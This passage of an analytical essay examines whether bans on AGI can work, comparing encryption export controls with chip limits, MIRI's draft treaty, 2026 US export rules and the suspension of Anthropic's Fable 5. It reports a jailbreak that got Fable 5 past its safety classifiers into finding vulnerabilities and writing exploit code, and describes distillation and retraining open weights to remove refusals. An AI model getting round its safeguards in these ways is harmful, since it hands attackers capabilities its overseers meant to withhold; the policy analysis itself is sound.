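Much depends on that second step. Suppose a ban has a 99 percent chance of stopping each group able to build AGI, and the groups decide independently. If there are ten such groups, the chance that the ban stops them all is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. If there are a thousand, the chance that the same ban stops them all is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. In reality the groups would influence one another, since one country's defection might persuade others to follow, but the number of capable groups would still matter a great deal.

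Sotala and Yampolskiy described one way the second step could come true. Computer hardware might improve faster than AI software, and by some estimates supercomputers already rivalled the human brain. When somebody wrote the right program, there would be enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies. They called this a computing overhang. A ban would then have to stop people from thinking of the program and writing it, which is close to what the encryption controls failed to do.

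But this was only a possibility. The supercomputers of 2012 belonged to governments and large institutions, so the second step also required hardware to become much cheaper or AI software to become much more efficient. Sotala and Yampolskiy allowed that AGIs might be expensive to develop at first but cheap to copy afterwards. If so, the PGP precedent would apply to the copies, but the people who wanted a halt hoped to stop development before any AGI existed.

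Muehlhauser's point about hardware is also a problem for the second step. If plentiful computing power lets programmers succeed with cruder methods, people with only a few computers need better methods, which fewer people will be able to invent. A small project might still succeed, but it would need more talent or luck. Another LessWrong contributor, who liked the idea of delaying AGI but thought it impractical, wrote that advanced technology always comes from the same superpowers, such as the United States and Russia. If that were true of AGI, a halt would need the agreement of only a few governments. They might refuse, but that would be a failure of diplomacy and would have little to do with PGP.

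The third step is stronger, though it too depends on the size of the project. Nobody could have inspected every personal computer for suspicious code, but a project that filled a building with machines would be easier to find, even if inspectors could not understand its code.

Even if all the steps are correct, it follows only that nobody can keep everyone from building AGI. A ban could still delay it. Goertzel and Pitt thought a leaky ban would slow development somewhat, and Muehlhauser thought limits on hardware would delay it. So these sceptics did not accept the third part of the futility claim, that controls do not even cause delay. They thought a delay would be hard to maintain or would help the wrong people. The history of encryption gives little guidance on either point.

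### Whether the precedent shaped the belief

Many people in the field doubted that a halt could work, and there are three possible explanations. They might have drawn this conclusion from the encryption controls and said so. They might have picked it up from friends and colleagues who had lived through the Crypto Wars. Or they might have reached it from general facts about competition and computers, and would have held it even if the controls had succeeded.

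The 2012 exchange is the clearest evidence for direct influence. A reader who wanted to delay AGI received the Schneier quotation, accepted that specific controls were hopeless and then proposed something much more drastic. But the same reply also linked to a longer argument and mentioned carbon emissions, so it is hard to say how much the encryption example contributed. The reply's writer already believed that a halt would fail and gave the encryption example third.

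The cypherpunks and the Extropians had members in common, and some people on LessWrong knew cryptography well. Yet when these people wrote about cryptography and AI, they often drew lessons that were not about the export fight. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) says that studying cryptography once gave its author hope that better security could make a difference. It argues that cryptography was an exception, because attackers had the advantage in almost every other kind of security. That lesson is about how well encryption works and does not depend on the government's attempts to restrict it.

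In a second LessWrong discussion, *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention*, a user called snarles worried that whoever controlled AGI might come to rule most of humanity. Snarles thought secret advances in codebreaking would make this more likely and wanted all cryptography research to be open. One argument was that cyber weapons, including cryptography, need no factories, so a country could develop them secretly despite a global ban.

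Nobody in the discussion mentioned the export controls, although the subject was cryptography, AGI and bans, and one participant claimed to know more about cryptography than anyone else on the site. Another person asked, "Has anyone ever suggested a global ban on cryptography or anything similar?" American export law was never a global ban, but somebody who thought of the Crypto Wars as the standard proof that bans fail would probably have mentioned them in reply.

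Goertzel knew the Extropians' ideas well and wrote at length about why a ban on AGI would fail. He looked for historical parallels in that passage and discussed nuclear weapons, nuclear power and pollution, but not encryption. A few years later, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann said they expected knowledge of how to build AGI to "proliferate rapidly". They cited the drug trade as evidence that a large illegal activity can survive heavy surveillance, and compared the effort against it to the prohibition of alcohol.

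Independent reasoning is therefore the best explanation for the written arguments. Goertzel and Pitt's argument from competition, like Vernor Vinge's before it, does not depend on the encryption precedent. Muehlhauser's contrast between nuclear material and computers resembles one that Joy drew in 2000, though Joy used it to reach a different conclusion. If the export controls had lasted another twenty years, Goertzel and Pitt could still have published the same passage, and the reader who quoted Schneier would have had one fewer example.

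The written record may understate the precedent's influence, since people rarely explain what everyone around them already believes. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that Bostrom's forthcoming book would "barely scratch the surface" of what researchers at the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute had worked out in conversation. Encryption may have come up often in those conversations. The reader who cited the precedent described the controls only through a quotation, as if the story were already familiar.

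## Whether control of chips answers the precedent, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute thought that nobody could enforce a ban on AI research, partly because the work needed only "a few computers". In 2025 researchers at the same organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed enforcing a ban by restricting computer chips. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty that limits how many chips anyone may keep together outside a monitored building. The limit is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

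Since the 1990s, leading AI systems have become very expensive to make. Volunteers abroad could continue developing PGP on their own computers, but they cannot easily do the same with a system that takes thousands of scarce chips to train. The case for controlling chips depends on this difference, so it weakens if better methods let people train such systems on fewer chips.

### What a training run needs

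To train a language model, a computer gives it text in small pieces called tokens, usually short words or parts of longer ones, and checks how well the model predicts each token. It then adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve the predictions. Engineers estimate that this takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight for each token. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 operations (6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion).

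An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, though a real training run might use half that. At half speed, one chip would need 63 years to do 10^24 operations, while a thousand together would need 23 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They class both as near the frontier in late 2025, so the most advanced systems probably took more.

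*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to create a model and its scores on standard tests. It also reports that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade, which would multiply it several hundred times. The correlation probably overstates the effect of compute alone, since newer models also had better methods and data. Still, the leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers, which they would have little reason to do if a few clever programmers could get the same results without it.

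Current AI doesn't fit the older assumption that a few people would build AGI on cheap computers. That assumption could still prove correct if somebody finds a much cheaper way to build AGI.

### Chips compared with software

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues made the case for governing AI through its hardware, citing four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, meaning that officials or owners can deny people access to the chips, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or trained models. It is easy to measure. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of its production, including chip design, fabrication and the manufacture of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet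 light.

The officials who tried to control encryption largely had only the third of these advantages. They could check the length of a key, but writing a new cipher took no rare parts or unusual amount of electricity. Counting operations gives regulators the kind of measurable limit that Goertzel and Pitt could not find for general intelligence.

Smuggling also works differently for chips. A single copy of PGP abroad could be copied for everyone there, but a secret project that needs a thousand chips has to smuggle all of them, and each shipment gives customs officers another chance to notice.

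Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each chip and its buyer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Officials could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a trusted computer. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. Since the signal has to go there and back, a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the computer. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but could not make it look closer. With several such computers, officials could tell which country a chip was in, and the chip could switch itself off if it was in the wrong one.

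They admit that such features would not be perfectly secure and could only supplement export controls. They are more confident that satellite pictures would easily reveal hidden data centres. That is plausible for the largest sites, but a thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts, plus cooling, and would fit into an ordinary industrial building. To find a project of that size, officials would have to rely more on sales records than on satellite pictures.

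*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Rather than call for a halt by treaty, it expects the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems about to give one of them dominance. Data centres are good targets because they are hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and, by the paper's estimate, raise the total cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. The paper suggests that the resulting stalemate might postpone superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If this is right, chips would make delay possible even between governments that do not trust each other, but at the risk of a war that a treaty would be meant to avoid.

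### A treaty to halt AI

The idea of a treaty based on compute is a little older. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. At the time, few people had written out such an agreement in detail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues start from that claim and describe a halt enforced by a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller runs. People could keep using existing AI systems.

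Member states would find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and gather the larger collections into monitored buildings. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips. They would check whether a data centre was running finished models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

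The limit of 16 chips fits the two thresholds fairly well. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to do 10^22 operations and four years to do 10^24. Less precise arithmetic, which many chips can do faster, might halve these times. Somebody with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the monitoring threshold unnoticed, but would need years or many more chips to reach the threshold for the ban.

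The ban is strict enough that training DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

They also estimate how much time a partial halt would gain. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without making others comply, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough guesses cover only the time needed to reach the present frontier, not the time it would then take to build superintelligence. On this view, two governments account for most of the problem, rather than the countless programmers usually expected to ignore a ban, and together those governments would have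 enough influence to bring in or suppress the rest.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. In its April 2026 *Summary* of its views, MIRI suggests that governments unwilling to stop could first build an "off switch", the means to find and shut down dangerous projects if they later decide to. It warns that controlling chips will become much less promising if more companies and countries learn to make them before anyone acts.

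### Chip exports since October 2022

The United States already restricts AI chips, though to stay ahead of China rather than to halt anything. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also handles encryption exports, limited China's access to advanced AI chips. According to BIS, these controls, which it reinforced in October 2023, restrict China's ability to buy and make such chips.

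The second part has no good parallel in the encryption rules. Foreign companies could write their own encryption without American help, but to make advanced chips they need equipment from a handful of suppliers. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreigners make with American technology, even after those chips are inside a foreign server.

Chinese companies still found a gap in the controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips while demand in China collapsed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres in those countries rented computing time to Chinese customers, so data crossed the border but the chips never entered China.

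Renting chips to customers raises again one of the difficulties of the Crypto Wars, when people disagreed about whether posting a program on the internet was an export. For years BIS advised that a company providing computing power was not exporting anything, because it sent its customer no goods, software or technology. But the company can stop a customer from using rented chips by cutting off access, whereas a downloaded copy of PGP can be used forever.

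Some chips may have gone to China illegally. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* says that Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H100, had turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. These cases suggest that the controls can be evaded, but they don't establish how many chips got through.

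The government's own changes of policy may have mattered more. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and gave countries different allowances. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. At the same time it called renting chips to train models for Chinese companies a warning sign of military use, but did not ban the practice outright.

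The United States then relaxed its limits on direct sales. In January 2026, officials began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps sales of each product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States. If American customers bought 200,000 of a chip, customers in China and Macau could buy up to 100,000 with licences, which is more than a smuggler would be likely to supply.

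In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that a company with its headquarters or parent in China needs a licence even for chips it uses outside China. That requirement dated from November 2023, so the reminder suggests some exporters had not been following it.

Politics explains some of the delays. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The encryption controls had also set departments against each other, but the complaint then was that spies had too much influence over trade. In 2026 the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of a rule for the Commerce Department to issue.

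It is hard to tell how far the chip controls have set China back. The six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimate is short after three years of restrictions, but without them China might have been level or ahead. A halt would also change the purpose of the controls. The United States currently wants to keep making the chips it denies to China, which gives China every reason to evade the limits and build its own industry. Under a treaty, China would accept limits in exchange for limits on the United States.

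### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Those other countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea.

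The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 16,000 and the limit equals 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. At the price Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost about $23 million.

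WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. The Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a small order. But a Chinese company can still rent 750 H100s without triggering the new requirement, and at half speed those chips could do 10^24 operations in 31 days, enough for a training run that MIRI's treaty would ban. The limit may be acceptable to a government that wants to slow a rival's largest projects, but it would be far too high for a halt.

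The rule applies to chips even after their sale. A data centre that already owns them needs permission before it starts renting more than the limit to companies from the listed countries. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must find out who a centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the centre cannot or will not tell them, the exporters are presumed to have known about a violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this extends to a customer from an unrestricted country that is training a model for a Chinese firm.

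Separate licence requirements apply to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they submit monthly reports. The rule also requires chip factories to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. Few companies can make such chips, so officials can use this requirement to reach many buyers at once.

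Under one exception, a data centre may exceed the limit if it provides computing power only for programs that recommend products or content, as online shops do, and the exporter reports this. A system that generates new content does not qualify. Counting chips is therefore not enough to apply this exception. Somebody also has to check what the chips are doing, which is the difficulty that Muehlhauser and others expected with AI programs in general.

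The rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of some advanced models (National Law Review, 2026). The government had never enforced that control. The same document extends restrictions on machines, which people cannot copy as they can weights. This fits the lesson many people drew from the Crypto Wars, but officials were discarding the whole Biden framework and may not have been judging weights in particular.

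The new rule's legality is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power under existing law. The House passed the bill, but it did not become law, and BIS went ahead with the rule anyway. BIS also says that the 2023 rule already covered an exporter who supplied chips on behalf of a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Many companies had thought it did not, and BIS has told violators to report themselves.

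### Training in many places

BIS counts "linked data centres" together if they pool their computing. Otherwise a company could stay below the limit by putting 700 chips in each of several buildings. A treaty that allowed 16 chips at any site could be evaded in the same way. A hundred offices with 16 H100s each would have 1,600 chips, which could do 10^24 operations in about two weeks if they worked together as well as chips in one building.

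Groups of chips connected only by the internet would normally be slow to train a large model together, because they must exchange so much data. In a common training method, each group works on different text and then shares its changes to the weights with all the others. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, one set of changes is 140 gigabytes. Sending it over an internet connection that carries a billion bits a second would take about 19 minutes. If the chips did ten seconds of work between exchanges, they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

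Engineers can reduce the waiting by letting each site train alone for longer. With 500 steps of ten seconds between exchanges, a site would train for 83 minutes and then spend 19 minutes sending its changes, or less if it compressed them. The sites' versions of the model drift apart between exchanges, so training may need more steps to reach the same quality. Each site also has to hold a complete model in memory, or split it in ways that add traffic. These constraints slow training across scattered sites but do not rule it out.

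Using a hundred small offices instead of one data centre would affect a halt mainly by making violations harder to detect. The group would still need to buy 1,600 controlled chips, for about $50 million, and keep a hundred sites secret. Tracking chips from the factory would therefore be more effective against such a project than searching for large buildings. Tracking would work best on new chips, since officials may never find all those that companies sold before it began.

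### Better algorithms

A more serious difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, such as improving the model's design, choosing better training text or wasting fewer operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, at a fixed amount of compute, models improve rapidly over time. By the time a treaty came into force, a run of 10^24 operations might produce a much more capable model than it did in 2025.

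If the compute needed for some dangerous ability falls by the same factor every year, the number of years it takes to fall a thousandfold is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of that factor. If it falls threefold each year, this is 6.908 ÷ 1.099, or about 6.3 years.

| Assumed fall in required compute each year | Time to a tenfold fall | Time to a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
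| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

If the computing power needed fell a thousandfold, a project that needs 16,000 H100s today could manage with 16, the number that MIRI's treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the threshold for the ban from 10^24 operations to 10^21, a tenth of the level at which monitoring now begins. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about 23 days. Officials would then have to police individual owners of ordinary equipment, as they would have had to do with PGP.

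These rates are assumptions, and the difference between six years and less than two matters greatly to anyone planning a halt. The calculations also assume a constant rate, but progress could slow if the easiest savings come first, or speed up if AI systems help researchers find new ones. A saving that works on small models may not help large ones, and testing it on large ones takes chips that a treaty would restrict. Past progress also shows only how fast people learned to reproduce abilities that some model already had. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows how much compute the fall would start from.

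Chip controls therefore answer the encryption precedent only for a while. A fixed limit on compute weakens over time, as a fixed key length does, because better methods achieve more with the same number of operations. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but this would increasingly burden everyone who uses powerful computers for other purposes.

MIRI proposes restricting research as well. Its draft treaty would ban work that advances AI towards superintelligence and work that would make violations harder to detect. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. In its summary, MIRI proposes limits on publishing algorithms that would greatly reduce the compute needed, and wants to steer important researchers towards safer subjects.

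This part of the proposal most resembles the encryption controls and has the worst record. The NSA lost control of cryptography research long before the government stopped limiting encryption products, partly because the work could continue abroad. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers when the NSA began reviewing their papers, and AI has far more.

An international ban would have an advantage that the NSA lacked, because researchers could not continue the forbidden work abroad if China and the other main research countries enforced the same rules. It would also help that many of the people who know how to train the largest models work for a few companies, which have more to lose than a professor does. But Xerox had business to protect too, and a single leaked copy was enough to make Merkle's encryption paper public.

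## Attempts to control trained AI models, 2023 to 2026

Limits on chips and research are meant to keep a dangerous model from being built. Once a developer has trained one, officials can only try to control who uses it. A trained model resembles PGP in that it is a file, in this case of numbers called weights, but what officials can do depends on who has the file. If anyone can download the weights, nobody can recall the copies. If the weights stay on a company's servers, customers can only send questions and receive answers, and the company can cut them off at any time. Other developers may still copy some of the model's abilities by training their own model on its answers.

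### Weights that anyone can download

The best-known leak of model weights happened in early 2023. Meta gave the weights of its language model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for them. About a week after Meta announced the model, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could do nothing about those on private computers. As with Ralph Merkle's paper in 1989, one recipient was enough to defeat the owner's decision to limit distribution. That July, Meta published the weights of the next version and allowed most people and businesses to use them.

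The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 130 gigabytes, which takes about three hours to download at 100 million bits a second. The smallest had 7 billion weights. Hobbyists shortened each weight to four bits, which reduced the file to about 3.5 gigabytes, and ran the model on a laptop. So the smallest model was about as easy to copy and use as PGP.

Larger models are nearly as easy to copy but much harder to run. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per weight. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 13 chips. They would cost about $400,000 at the 2025 price, although somebody who needed them for a week could rent them. Controlling chips can therefore limit how many people run a leaked model and how heavily they use it, but it is unlikely to stop a foreign government or a large company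 from running it.

Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to answer requests its maker trained it to refuse. The maker can't prevent this or find out that it happened.

Open-weight models matter less to a government if they are far behind the models that companies keep private. Katie Moussouris runs a security company and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she predicted in June 2026 that many foreign and open-weight systems would match Anthropic's newest models within months. At the start of July, Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks. Neither claim measures the gap precisely, because Moussouris was arguing against export controls and two models with equal test scores may not be equally useful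 in a real attack.

The gap between closed and open-weight models limits what a control on closed models can achieve. If open-weight models reach some ability six months after closed ones, restricting the closed ones can keep that ability from a determined foreign user for six months at most, unless the restriction also slows the open-weight developers. Six months might still be worth having, because a bank could repair its software before attackers got a tool for finding the flaws.

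### Copying a model through its answers

One way to slow down other developers is to stop them from learning from closed models through distillation. In distillation, developers send a strong model many questions, save the answers and train a weaker model to produce the same ones. If the strong model answers a question about faulty code with "overflow", and the weaker model gave that word a probability of only 10 percent, training adjusts the weaker model's weights to raise that probability. After enough examples, the weaker model also gives better answers to questions that nobody asked the strong model.

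Copying a model this way can take very little computation. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens. Training a model with 70 billion weights on them, at six operations per weight per token, takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or about ten days on one H100 at half speed. (In practice several chips would share the work, because such a model doesn't fit in the memory of one.) Training the same model from scratch took about 10^24 operations in the earlier example, over 2,000 times as many. The copier needs a fairly good model to start with, but can use an open-weight one.

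The copy is usually incomplete. The weaker model can learn only what appears in the answers, so it learns little about subjects the strong model refuses to discuss. From a billion tokens, it may learn to explain faulty code but not to carry out a long attack. The company can also close the accounts of customers who send suspiciously many questions, though a careful copier would spread the questions over many accounts.

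A model on a company's servers is therefore not completely safe from copying. Cutting off access stops the copier from collecting more answers, but the copier keeps those already saved and can publish the finished copy as a file.

### The 2025 control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mostly with chips but also created an export control on model weights, category 4E091. According to Mondaq, the control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting any later training. That much training would take 25,000 H100s about three months at half their peak speed. BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold but expected the most advanced models to reach it soon.

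Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and officials would normally have refused licences for countries outside a favoured list. Companies based in the favoured countries could have received weights without a licence if they met certain conditions, and they would not have needed one for their permanent foreign employees. The rule would also have applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export law.

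It left out three kinds of model:

- any model whose weights somebody had already published
- a closed model built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher
- a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published one

Andrew Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains the first exemption by saying that weights are practically impossible to contain once published. He was writing about a different dispute, but his explanation fits the rule. Officials accepted the first part of the futility claim, that nobody can recall copies. They did not accept that controls can't delay the spread of a technology, or they would have had no reason to restrict unpublished weights.

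The exemption also seems to have let developers avoid the control by publishing their weights. The encryption rule of January 2000 had treated free source code in much the same way. Few companies would have published the weights of their best models, since that would have given away what they had spent a fortune to make.

Under the third, broader exemption, if somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, companies could freely export the weights of any closed model trained with fewer. According to Mondaq, the exemption applied no matter who had published the model, so a Chinese company could have loosened an American control by giving its own weights away. The exemption thus took account of foreign availability, which officials had been free to ignore when encryption was on the munitions list.

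Counting operations also failed to cover distillation. The copied model in the example above would have taken about 10^24 operations in total, a hundredth of the threshold, no matter how much it had learned from a controlled model. The government never enforced 4E091, so nobody knows how much these gaps would have mattered.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

When the government did restrict trained models, it did so in a letter to one company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

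Since April, Anthropic had been giving selected companies access to a model called Mythos so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Some of the safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block any that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

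Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a method of getting past these safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

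The two sides disagree about what happened next. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that officials contacted the company on 12 June without warning, demanded that it fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. A senior White House official said the administration had begged the company for hours to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort". NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which quotes the official, describes about 24 hours of efforts to get Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily.

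The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes from it. Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before it gave either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter expressly covered deemed exports, so giving a French engineer in San Francisco access to either model counted as an export.

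Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, including American customers. Its other models stayed available. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using or working on the two models.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain what had made the order necessary. He relied on laws that let the government control civilian technology if an adversary's military could use it for intelligence. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he named the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Naming that risk is not evidence that anyone was about to use the models this way.

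The day after the order, President Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had been warned about the jailbreak, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the problem as not serious and refused to fix it, and that officials had then acted reluctantly. He accused the company of putting the availability of a consumer product ahead of safety.

The White House may have had another reason for its export limits on Anthropic. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and noted that China might copy the model by distillation. This came from one unnamed person, who did not identify the group or say how it got in. Anthropic said that officials had never raised the matter with it, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export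 Precedent* (2026).

If the suspicion was correct, cutting off access made more sense as a response to the group than to the jailbreak, because it would have stopped the group from collecting more of the model's answers. But the suspicion would not explain why the government had to stop American customers' foreign staff from using Fable 5. An order this broad fits a hurried decision better than a plan to stop one group.

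Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over the military use of its models. In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) reports an unnamed source's suggestion that officials resented the company for asking Moussouris, whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat", to review Amazon's findings. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had influenced the decision. The public evidence can't settle this, and such suspicions are hard to answer because the order gives no detailed reasons.

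### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing every model with a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear standards and a fair and transparent process.

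Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and says that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single demonstration of an attack, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. Anthropic was testing its own case, but the tests were specific enough for rivals and officials to repeat.

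Independent experts mostly supported Anthropic on this point. About a hundred security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. They considered the Mythos models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. In the letter, they named the open-weight model Kimi among those with similar abilities.

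Moussouris thought the order would mainly hurt people defending their own systems. Finding a flaw is the first step in repairing it, so she believed developers could not remove a model's ability to find flaws without making it worse at defence. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export agreement that had tightened limits on encryption in 1998, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported flaws and responded to attacks, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions. AI Village, a group that had helped draft the open letter, accepted in its statement *On Fable and Export Controls* that governments may regulate such technology but objected that many of the programmers who maintain widely used free software are not American.

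The claim that rivals could do the same is well supported for what Amazon found, but less so for Mythos 5 as a whole. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. An earlier Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. The signatories' phrase "not uniquely good" therefore conflicts with what Anthropic, the company they were defending, said about its model. If Anthropic is right, a foreign intelligence service with full access to Mythos 5 would have gained hacking abilities it could not get from Kimi.

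Hoefer describes two tests a government could use to decide when to control a model. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. He finds serious arguments for both. The first test avoids needlessly harming American companies, but requires officials to know what every other model in the world can do. The second is easier to apply and allows the government to act before an ability has spread, but it could cover almost every advanced model. Lutnick's letter did not reveal which test he had used. Under the first test, the jailbreak was a poor reason for the order, but restricting Mythos 5 was easier to defend.

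### The terms of return

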